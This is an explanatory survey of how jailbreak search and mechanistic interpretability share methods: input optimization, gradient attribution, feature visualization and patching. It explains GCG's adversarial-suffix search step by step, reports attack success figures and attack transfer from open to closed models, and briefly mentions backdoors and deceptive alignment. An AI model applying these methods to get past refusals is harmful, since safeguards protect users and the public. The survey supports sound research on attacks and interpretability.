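# The shared methods of jailbreak search and mechanistic interpretability

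## What do jailbreak search and mechanistic interpretability have in common?

Jailbreak search is the search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a safety-trained language model comply with requests it should refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, and others are short unreadable strings that a program finds by calculation and trial. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what happens inside a model between the input and the output. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

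Jailbreak search and mechanistic interpretability have different aims, but much of the daily work is the same. Researchers in both fields search for inputs, trace outputs back to their causes, and alter the numbers a model computes between input and output.

### From text to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this step hundreds of times for a long answer. In a chat product, the software first puts the user's message into a chat template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the message, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the text from that last marker.

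*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation inside a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings of the input tokens are the starting values of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from the current and earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time and contains the model's neurons. If the vector at some position is x when a layer begins, attention turns it into x + a, and the MLP turns that into x + a + m. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then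 converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, the only position that can attend to the whole input.

Each attention head and MLP contributes by addition, so the final logits are a sum of one term for each of them and one for the original embedding. A researcher can therefore measure how much a given head pushed the model towards a given word. This covers only the head's direct effect and leaves out any effect it has by changing what later layers compute.

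Both fields also use the gradient, which lists how fast one number changes as each of many other numbers changes. During training, developers compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to its weights, then adjust the weights to reduce the error. An attacker or interpretability researcher usually leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient of some output, such as the logit of a particular word, with respect to the input embeddings or an internal activation. Ferrando and colleagues describe this gradient as the sensitivity of the prediction to each part of the input. It is accurate only for small changes, so it can mispredict the effect of replacing one token with another, which is a larger change.

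### Refusals and jailbreaks

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large corpus, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and behave safely. According to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), safety training usually uses human preferences and feedback from other AI systems. People or models judge which of several answers is better, and training makes answers of that kind more probable. For some categories of request, the better answer is a refusal. The model therefore generates refusals token by token, through the same layers as its other answers.

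Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P, which the model should refuse, by submitting a modified prompt P′. They sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and did not score the answers for accuracy.

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make refusing conflict with the first two. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to process a request in an unusual format but never have learned to refuse it. Attacks based on these ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts evaluated on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and other models of that time. Wei and colleagues concluded that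 larger models alone would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in the training objective.

Those models are long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the same two explanations and reports evidence for the second. Safeguards now vary a great deal between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports tests of four frontier models under identical conditions. The safeguards on two of the models held, while those on the other two were broken for under $300 each.

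### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader judges to have produced the harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most studies count harmful requests rather than attempts, and that they differ in how many tries each request gets. If a single reply to some request is harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful reply in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that chance is 98%.

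The number 392 comes from a real comparison. A research team reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that uses gradients to propose single-token swaps in a prompt. The team had picked the best of 392 replies per request for its own method but drawn only one reply per request for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that these figures cannot show which method is more effective. They also found that repeating the unmodified requests to one older model could give a success rate close to the best reported in a published comparison of jailbreaks.

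Graders also introduce errors. The expected score is the true success rate times the share of real successes that the grader catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In one worked example, two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet their measured rates are 60% and 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that unreadable suffixes increase grader error, because they may provoke garbled replies that graders mistake for harmful ones. Researchers who use optimized attacks to study a model's internals need to account for this.

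Some current trackers state what they count. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a safeguard breaks within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, it lists 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. A low rate is not enough by itself, since a model that refused everything would score zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

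### What interpreters look for

The basic unit of interpretability is the feature, a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as a sentence being in French or a request being dangerous. Ferrando and colleagues say that the field has no agreed definition of a feature. The common working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space of all values that a vector such as the residual stream can take. On this assumption, the further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Sharkey and colleagues find good support for the claim that some concepts are represented this way. The stronger claim that all concepts are has failed for some models.

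A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. To build a probe that detects dangerous requests, the researcher collects dangerous and harmless examples, records the activations for each, and fits a line or plane that separates the two groups. A probe can only find properties that somebody thought to label. It also finds correlations, so it may succeed by using information that the model itself never uses.

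A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which may have far more entries than the activation has dimensions. This rewriting loses some information. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers put an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. An SAE's features also depend on its training data. SAEs trained on text in chat format have a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on general text tend to lack.

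To show that a feature or component does something, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they change an internal value while the model runs and watch the output. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France and another for the capital of Italy. Activation patching copies an activation from the Italian run into the French one. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carried information about the country. The test can't detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

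### Three shared operations

| Operation | The attacker's question | The interpreter's question |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an input | Which text makes the model comply? | Which text makes this neuron or feature respond most strongly? |
| Find what caused the output | Which tokens or components led to the refusal? | Which tokens or components led to this answer? |
| Change an internal state | Which change to the activations stops the refusal? | What does the model do differently when this activation changes? |

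The overlap between the two fields predates chat models. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of work on attacks against neural networks, observes that most methods for producing counterfactual explanations amount to adversarial attacks, and vice versa. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have altered the model's decision, which is also what an attacker looks for. Interpretability methods for tracing the causes of a model's behavior have also been applied to jailbreaks. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) uses one to link a Llama 2 chat model's jailbroken replies to a compact subnetwork. The best-known example of changing a model's internal state involves the refusal direction, a direction in activation space. Removing it reduces refusals, and adding it causes them.

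The standards of proof are quite different, however. An attacker only has to make the model comply, while an interpretability researcher with a striking result still has to test the explanation it suggests. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability by Räuker and colleagues, criticizes the field for too often treating hypotheses as conclusions.

### Casper's four links

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in 2023 that the study of interpretability and the study of adversarial attacks are inseparable. In an interview that year with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, he called them "inextricably connected" and gave four reasons:

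1. Networks that resist attacks better are easier to interpret, and networks that are easier to interpret resist attacks better.
2. Interpretability tools can help people design attacks, and this is a good use for them.
3. Attacks are often interpretability tools themselves.
4. Mechanistic interpretability and latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations, are the two approaches best equipped to deal with deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and testing but would behave badly in circumstances that the tests do not include.

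The evidence for the first link comes mostly from image classifiers. Bereska (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, cites findings that classifiers trained to resist attacks produce visualizations closer to human perception, and that one method of making explanations clearer also makes networks harder to fool. He adds that the reasons remain poorly understood. These findings don't establish whether the same is true of language models and jailbreaks.

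For the second link, Casper argued that exploiting a network takes real understanding of it, so a successful attack can test an interpretability tool. This seems right, though many attacks succeed without any understanding. The third link is looser. Casper said that knowing which inputs fool a network is already a kind of interpretation, but conceded that it might not be a rich one. Filan gave the good example of an AI system that was trained to beat the best Go programs and found a strategy a decent human player could watch and copy. People learned something about the programs that they could put into words, but they can learn much less from an unreadable suffix.

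The fourth link depends on what future systems turn out to be like, but researchers can study a version of it today with backdoors, which are behaviours that someone plants in a model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger, so there is a case for searching the model's internals as well. An earlier list of links in *Toward Transparent AI* counts the two halves of Casper's first link separately and leaves out deception.

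### Who can see inside

Most of this overlap depends on white-box access, the ability to read a model's weights, activations and gradients. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and see the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists which techniques each level of access permits. Black-box access is enough for hand-written jailbreaks, but not for gradient-based attacks, attacks on internal activations or mechanistic interpretability. Other levels fall in between, such as an interface that lets an outside auditor run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it.

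Sharkey and colleagues suggest that this could favour defenders. Developers can look inside their own models and users generally cannot, so a developer who attacks a model with every internal tool and fails has some grounds for confidence. But anyone can download an open-weight model and have full access to it, and attacks that work on one model sometimes work on another. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on the closed models of 2023 came from white-box searches on open ones. Attacks still transfer this way. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, describes jailbreaks from small open-weight models that transferred directly to frontier systems.

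Does using attacks as probes give insight that makes models safer, or mainly a longer list of ways to break them? And does the overlap help defenders or attackers more, given that the same methods work for anyone who has the weights?

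## How does one search method find both jailbreaks and the text that most excites a neuron?

An attacker who wants a jailbreak and a researcher who wants to know what a neuron responds to can run almost the same program. It starts from some text, changes one token at a time, and keeps the changes that increase a chosen number, which is the probability of a compliant answer for the attacker and the neuron's activation for the researcher. Interpretability researchers had the idea first, for images, but needed techniques from the attack literature to make it work well on text.

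### Feature visualization in images

Feature visualization means optimizing an input so that a chosen neuron or feature responds as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, explains how this works for image models. The program starts from an image of random noise and computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel. It then adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats.

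Without constraints, the procedure fills the image with fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in particular. Olah and colleagues think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. To get a recognizable picture, researchers have to add constraints. They can penalize the noise, require the image to still activate the neuron when shifted or rotated slightly, or use a second model that has learned what real images look like. The strictest constraint is to accept only images from an existing dataset. Tighter constraints give more realistic images but make it harder to tell what came from the neuron and what came from the constraint.

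### Why text is harder

A pixel can change from green to red in small steps. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) points out that the word "green" can't change to "red" this way, because nothing in between is a word.

Embeddings are continuous, so a researcher could optimize the embedding vectors and then look up the matching words. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, using a small model trained on image captions. The optimized vectors didn't match any words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest real word was 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Replacing each vector with its nearest word produced text that excited the neurons less than captions found by searching the existing ones.

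A continuous relaxation is a compromise between vectors and words. In the Gumbel-Softmax version, each position holds a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary. The program adjusts the weights by gradient, with some random noise, and gradually lowers a "temperature" to concentrate the weight on fewer words. Poerner and colleagues found that this beat the caption search on their small model. Bäuerle and Wexler then tried it on BERT, a much more complex model, and got unpredictable results. In one run, "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but the search had given it a very low weight and could not get back to it later. Another neuron responded to "for" but not much to the words with the closest embeddings, so the gradient gives little guidance. PEZ, the method in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), keeps a continuous version of the prompt. At each step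 it rounds this version to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the unrounded version, so that small changes can add up until a token changes. It worked well for finding short prompts that made an image generator reproduce the content of a picture.

### From HotFlip to GCG

The method that eventually worked on large language models uses only real tokens at every step. It swaps one token for another, using the gradient to estimate which swaps are worth trying.

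The guess comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), an attack on a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Testing every possible letter change would require running the classifier once for each. HotFlip estimates the effects of all of them from one forward pass, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. In one story about a township's birthday, changing a single letter of the word "mood" moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". When allowed to change up to a tenth of the letters, the attack produced confident mistakes on more than 90% of the stories. The changes reduced human readers' median accuracy by less than two percentage points.

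Interpretability researchers then borrowed the idea. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, names both uses in its title. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, including Wallace, developed the next method, *AutoPrompt* (2020), to find out what a language model had learned before any fine-tuning. They distrusted probes for this purpose because a probe has its own learned parameters and can succeed even when the model lacks the knowledge being tested. Instead, they turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question and searched for extra tokens that helped the model fill the blank correctly.

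One of their tasks was to tell whether a film review was positive. The model RoBERTa was right 85% of the time with a sentence the researchers wrote by hand, and 91% of the time with the tokens from the search, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Shin and colleagues argue that such results give a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because a prompt that gets the right answers shows that the ability was already there. This seems mostly right, although a search that uses labelled examples can also encode some of the task in the prompt. They guarded against the simplest version of that problem by measuring accuracy on separate data.

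*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to attacks again with GCG, which searches for an adversarial suffix, a short string that follows the user's request and causes a jailbreak. The search looks for a suffix that makes the model start its answer by agreeing to help. A model that starts this way will usually continue, so the search target can leave out the rest of the answer.

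### One step of the search

Call the whole prompt x and the target opening y. The quantity to reduce is the loss

L(x) = −log p(y | x),

which gets smaller as the target becomes more probable.

The search needs the gradient of the loss L with respect to the choice of token, but that choice is discrete, so L can't be differentiated with respect to it directly. Each token is therefore written as a one-hot vector. If the vocabulary has V tokens, this is a list of V numbers with a 1 in the chosen token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix gives the token's embedding, so the model's output is unchanged. L then has a gradient with respect to every entry in the vector, including the entries for tokens that were not chosen.

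Call this gradient gᵢ at position i. Replacing token a with token b changes a 1 to a 0 in one place and a 0 to a 1 in another, so the estimated change in the loss is

gᵢ[b] − gᵢ[a].

The second term is the same for every replacement at that position, so the most promising replacements are simply those with the most negative gᵢ[b]. (The gradient can also serve as a rough score of how much each token matters, which is a form of attribution.) One step of GCG then goes as follows:

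1. Compute the gradient for every position in the suffix, with one backward pass.
2. At each position, make a shortlist of the tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Draw a random sample of single swaps from all the shortlists, and run the model on each one to get its true loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest true loss, and start again from the new suffix.

The third item is there because a token swap is a large change, for which the gradient's estimate is often wrong. Suppose that the loss is 2.0 and that the sample contains three swaps:

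| Swap | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| B | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.3 |

A search that relied only on the estimate would choose A and raise the loss slightly, to 2.1. GCG tests all three and keeps B, which lowers the loss to 1.5 and raises the target's probability from about 14% to about 22%. C would also have been better than A, despite its weak estimate. If the shortlist had contained only A, the search would have missed both improvements.

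AutoPrompt tests its candidates in the same way, but it picks one position in advance and only considers replacements there, while GCG compares swaps across all positions. Zou and colleagues call this change seemingly minor, but it had a large effect. In their strictest test, the model had to output a particular harmful sentence word for word, so nobody had to judge whether an answer counted. On the open model Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded for 88% of the sentences and AutoPrompt for 25%, with the same number of candidates per step. PEZ and a Gumbel-Softmax method succeeded for none. On a Llama 2 chat model, GCG succeeded for 57%, AutoPrompt for 3% and the other two for none.

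When any real attempt to comply counted as a success, AutoPrompt's success rate on Vicuna was close to GCG's, at 95% compared with 99%. The better search mattered more on Llama 2, where a single GCG suffix, optimized on 25 requests, worked on 84% of 100 new ones, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's suffix. These percentages measure universality, or how many different requests the same suffix works on. They also give us a reason to think that a suffix can act on something more general than the wording of one request, although they don't show what that is.

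Researchers were still using this design in 2026. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) includes GCG as a comparison method and counts the computation in each step as one backward pass plus the forward passes for testing the candidates. Testing takes most of the computing time. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a predicted one and leaves the testing stage unchanged, which is possible because the gradient only decides which swaps get tested.

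### Aiming the search at a neuron

The same steps work for any number that has a gradient with respect to the input tokens, so y need not be a harmful answer and the target need not be an output. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) observed that attacks and feature visualization differ mainly in where the target is. The paper applied the search to neurons and other internal quantities, and called the result "dreaming" because text gives nothing to visualize.

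A search that only maximizes an activation tends to produce gibberish. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), therefore adds a term for fluency. For a prompt t with n tokens, it maximizes

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ · C(t).

Here f(t) is the activation of the chosen feature, and C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Cross-entropy is lower for ordinary text than for gibberish. For 12-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, the mean is 3.7 and the standard deviation is 1.1. Thompson and colleagues treat anything below about 6 as within the normal range.

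The weight λ sets how much activation the search trades for fluency. Suppose one prompt has an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 7, and another has an activation of 6 and a cross-entropy of 4. With λ = 0, the first scores higher, 8 to 6. With λ = 1, the scores are 8 − 7 = 1 and 6 − 4 = 2, so the second scores higher. The two tie at λ = 2/3. The best value of λ depends on the feature and on how readable a person needs the text to be.

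EPO deals with this by keeping a population of M prompts, each with its own λ. In every round, it makes several variants of each prompt by gradient-guided swaps, as in GCG, then pools all the variants and picks the best one for each λ. The results approximate a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on both activation and fluency. A person can then read along the frontier, from plain sentences with moderate activations to strange ones with high activations.

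GCG is the special case with M = 1 and λ = 0. Setting λ to zero removes the fluency term. Setting M to one leaves a single prompt to improve, so choosing the best variant is the same as GCG's last step. The method then becomes the jailbreak search when f(t) is the log probability of the target answer, which is −L in the notation above.

Thompson and colleagues found that EPO, despite its population, often gets stuck as GCG does, at a prompt that no single-token swap improves even though much better prompts exist. For example, an important word may consist of two tokens. If changing either token alone produces nonsense, the search never reaches the word it would get by changing both. To get unstuck, EPO discards all but one member of the population from time to time and rebuilds from that member.

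### Results on Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open language model. They first targeted an output rather than a neuron, searching for prompts that would make the model predict "dog" as the next word. They had to forbid prompts containing "dog", because otherwise the search often just repeated it. One of the more fluent results was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" ("animaux" is French for "animals"), with a cross-entropy of 4.5. A prompt that began "canine not running and shown by 1" favoured "dog" more strongly but was less fluent, with a cross-entropy of 5.8. Both prompts make some sense in hindsight.

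The most detailed case is a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases introducing an example. The prompt "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" reads almost normally and gave an activation of 7.3. The highest activation, 10.2, came from a line of broken text ending in "example". The search also found "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample", which are so rare that a researcher would have to scan a great deal of text to find them. Combinations such as "ie for example" activated the neuron particularly strongly, which suggests that it adds up evidence from several separate phrases. This would be hard to discover from normal writing because people seldom use two of these phrases in a row.

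But across 60 runs with different random starting points, the peak activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Thompson and colleagues also found that the neuron is reliably about examples only at activations above 5, and that many unrelated prompts activate it more weakly. Someone whose only run reached 2.4 would have had text with no clear connection to what activates the neuron most strongly. This method seems to require many runs before concluding anything about a neuron.

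EPO's results for a neuron in layer 3 were harder to interpret. It found text that activated the neuron more strongly than any dataset example, but the prompts included words like "modules" and "subsystem", numbered list items, and the word "depending". The researchers could not work out what these had in common. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, regardless of how good the search is.

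They also tried random directions in the residual stream, 50 in each of seven layers. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO's prompts aligned with these directions better than the best passages in a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile. When they restricted EPO to prompts with cross-entropy in the normal range, the dataset passages did slightly better. So EPO's advantage here came from text unlike what people normally write.

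Researchers have since used similar searches with other targets. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses GCG to find the replies that a reward model, which scores answers during training, rates highest and lowest. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) targets directions inside the model to find readable prompts that steer it away from traits such as sycophancy. These prompts significantly reduced sycophancy and a preference for short-term reward, and did much better than prompts written by hand. Researchers have also used GCG to find jailbreaks by targeting the refusal direction inside the model instead of an output.

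### Features from sparse autoencoders

Finding text that excites a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is harder than finding text that excites a neuron, although features should be better targets because each is more likely to represent a single thing. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) gives several reasons. Some features respond to only one token in the vocabulary, so the search may have little to guide it until it tries that token. SAE features also overlap in activation space, so weak activations can come from interference by other features and mislead the search. Finally, each feature needs its own search, and a researcher with thousands of features cannot spend hours of computing on each, as an attacker can justify doing for one jailbreak that works in many contexts.

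Cardoso and colleagues then measured how well GCG's gradient estimate identifies useful swaps. They took prompts from earlier searches on 50 features, tried many swaps on each, and recorded which ones raised the activation. Among the swaps GCG proposed, those at the top of the gradient ranking were hardly more likely to help than those further down, though the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. When they drew swaps from the language model's own predictions instead, they found many improvements that ranked low by gradient. The lowest-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. Swaps like C in the toy step above are common, and some never make the shortlist.

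The starting point also mattered. Searches that began from text the model had generated beat those that began from random tokens in 62% of cases. Even searches from the same start often reached very different activations, with a typical gap of a fifth of the feature's highest activation in the dataset.

ADAPT is designed to address these problems. Instead of starting from random text, it builds its first prompts with a beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once with tokens to which the language model assigns high probability and keeps the best. This step resembles BEAST, a gradient-free attack method. ADAPT then improves the prompts with a mixture of gradient-guided swaps and swaps drawn from the model's own predictions. It also divides the prompts into groups and reserves places for each group in the next round, so that near-copies of one early success cannot fill the population.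 The fluency penalty starts weak and increases gradually.

The main test used 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Cardoso and colleagues chose features that vary in how often they activate, how many different tokens they respond to, and how narrowly they respond within a passage. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST on 84.0%. GCG was the best of the older methods in early layers, and BEAST was slightly better than GCG in the last ones, which fits the decision to combine the two approaches.

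GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features, although EPO is more elaborate and was designed for this task. Cardoso and colleagues ran six independent GCG searches per feature and took the best result, whereas EPO uses its whole population to explore trade-offs between fluency and activation and tends to converge on versions of one prompt. The comparison measured only activation, so EPO got no credit for readable text. It still suggests that several independent searches activate a feature better than one search across a range of fluency weights.

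### Does fluency help?

Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG and found no evidence that it helped the search avoid dead ends or made the results easier to understand, the two reasons for wanting fluent prompts. Higher penalties lowered the activations across a set of difficult features. Three raters, one of them an author, scored how interpretable the prompts for 60 features were, from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (obvious, and a close match to the dataset examples). The penalty made no significant difference to the scores. For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly better than those of both versions of GCG.

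These ratings are the best evidence that a strong activation usually reflects a real pattern, but it is easy to read too much into them. The raters saw an explanation of the feature and its top dataset examples before they scored the prompts, so they were judging whether a prompt matched a known answer. That is easier than working out an unknown feature from the prompt alone. The researchers had also added ten features for which the search found stronger activations than the dataset did, and such extreme cases can raise a correlation. All the features came from one small model.

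Thompson and colleagues had more reason to want fluency, since a neuron can respond to many unrelated things and a reader may learn little from the most extreme prompts. Fluency may matter less for SAE features because each is more specific, but nobody has compared the two kinds of target using the same search. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of search, found that current methods struggle to combine strong activation with fluent text. Fluency also helps attackers because some filters reject prompts that look like gibberish, whereas a researcher studying a model's internals has no such filter to get past.

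### Optimized text or dataset examples?

The usual way to interpret a feature is still to run the model on a large body of text and read the passages that activate the feature most. This is efficient for surveys because one scan can cover thousands of features, while optimization must be rerun for each one. Optimization takes less compute when a researcher only cares about a few features, or about a combination of features that no dataset is likely to contain. Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that activated both a feature for Marvel films and a feature for magnets, and got a prompt containing "Stark magnet", which fits both because Tony Stark is a Marvel character.

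The more interesting argument for optimization is that it can help separate what activates a feature from the things that happen to accompany it in a dataset. Poerner and colleagues give an example from the part of their model that predicted what a picture would look like from its caption. For one neuron, the best five-word sequence in the captions was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48. The optimized sequence was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", which reached 64 (the misspelling was in the model's dictionary). The optimized sequences for this part of the model rarely contained words like "a" and "and". Those words were in the captions because people write captions in English, but someone who looked only at the captions might think the neuron responds to them.

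Optimization can also mislead, because it tends to return one extreme case. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in an image model whose optimized picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they required several pictures that differed from each other, some had no eyes, and the neuron appeared to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and one was a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Dataset examples also show weak and moderate activations, which optimization skips. Someone who looked only at the prompts that most activate the "example" neuron in Pythia would have missed that many unrelated texts activate it at lower levels.

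The common objection to optimized text is that it is unnatural. If nobody would write a string, its effect on a neuron may be a quirk of the model, unrelated to what the neuron normally does. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, many of the highest-scoring replies were ungrammatical. The paper calls them "superstimuli" and treats them as informative about what the reward model responds to. That is reasonable for a reward model, because another model will be trained to maximize its score and could exploit these quirks.

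How much the objection matters for a feature inside a language model depends on what the researcher wants to know. To learn what the feature does in normal use, a researcher should give more weight to dataset examples and be suspicious of a pattern that appears only in gibberish. Optimized text should count for more when the question is what could activate the feature, since an attacker doesn't have to write normal sentences. The two kinds of evidence work well together in practice. Optimized text suggests a hypothesis, such as that a neuron detects fur or adds up phrases about examples, and the researcher can test it on ordinary text and newly written prompts.

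Both methods find inputs that activate a feature, but a feature can activate strongly without influencing the answer much. Researchers need a causal intervention to find out how the model uses the feature.

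## How do the two fields work out which tokens and components matter?

An attacker choosing a token swap and a researcher looking for the attention heads behind an answer both have too many candidates to test one by one. Both fields therefore use the gradient to estimate the effect of every candidate at once, then test a few exactly. The estimate is often poor, which matters a lot for the studies that use it to explain jailbreaks.

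### One estimate for tokens and activations

Let M be any number computed from the model's output, such as the logit of one word minus the logit of another. Let a be a vector somewhere inside the model and δ a proposed change to it. If the change is small,

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ,

where ∇M(a) is the gradient of M with respect to a. The dot product multiplies each number's rate of change by the amount it changes, and adds up the results. This is a first-order approximation, which means that it treats M as a straight line from the starting point.

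For a token swap, a is the current token's embedding and δ is the new token's embedding minus the current one. *TAO-Attack* (2026), a paper on jailbreak search, writes GCG's ranking of swaps in this form, which gives the same number as GCG's estimate from the one-hot gradient.

In the earlier example of the capitals of France and Italy, let a be the output of a component inside the model, such as an attention head, on the French prompt, and let a′ be its output on the Italian one. Activation patching runs the model on the French prompt with a′ in place of a and measures the true change in M. Attribution patching skips the replacement and estimates the change as ∇M(a) · (a′ − a).

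Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, explain that attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together, whereas activation patching needs another forward pass for each. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* counts 1,592,881 edges (connections from one component's output to a later component's input) in a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. Patching every edge separately on 100 prompts would take about 159 million forward passes, while attribution patching would take about 300 passes in all.

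Attention knockout is an exact test for connections between token positions. An attention head computes a score for each position it can read from, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The researcher sets the score for one pair of positions to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero, so the later position can't read directly from the earlier one. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) does this in every layer to find which later tokens an adversarial suffix has to influence. Each knockout needs its own run of the model, as in activation patching. Information can take an indirect route through a third position, so a knockout that changes nothing doesn't prove that the connection was unused.

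### When the estimate fails

A function with one bend is enough to show the problem. For example, f(a) = max(0, a − 2) stays at zero until a reaches 2, then rises with a slope of 1.

| Change in a | Slope at the start | Estimated change in f | True change in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 × 4 = 0 | 3 |
| 5 to 1 | 1 | 1 × (−4) = −4 | −3 |

The estimate is exact when the whole move stays on one side of the bend. For a move from 1 to 5, it misses the effect completely because the function is flat near the starting point. For a move from 5 to 1, it overestimates the effect.

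The same thing happens in attention. Suppose a head gives some position a weight of 0.001. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 here. That rise takes the weight to about 0.5, but the initial gradient predicts an increase of only 0.007. Attribution patching can therefore miss a head that would attend to a different position on the other prompt.

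A poor choice of M can also make every estimate zero. Some researchers measure a patch's effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original's. Before any patch, the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using measures such as the logit difference.

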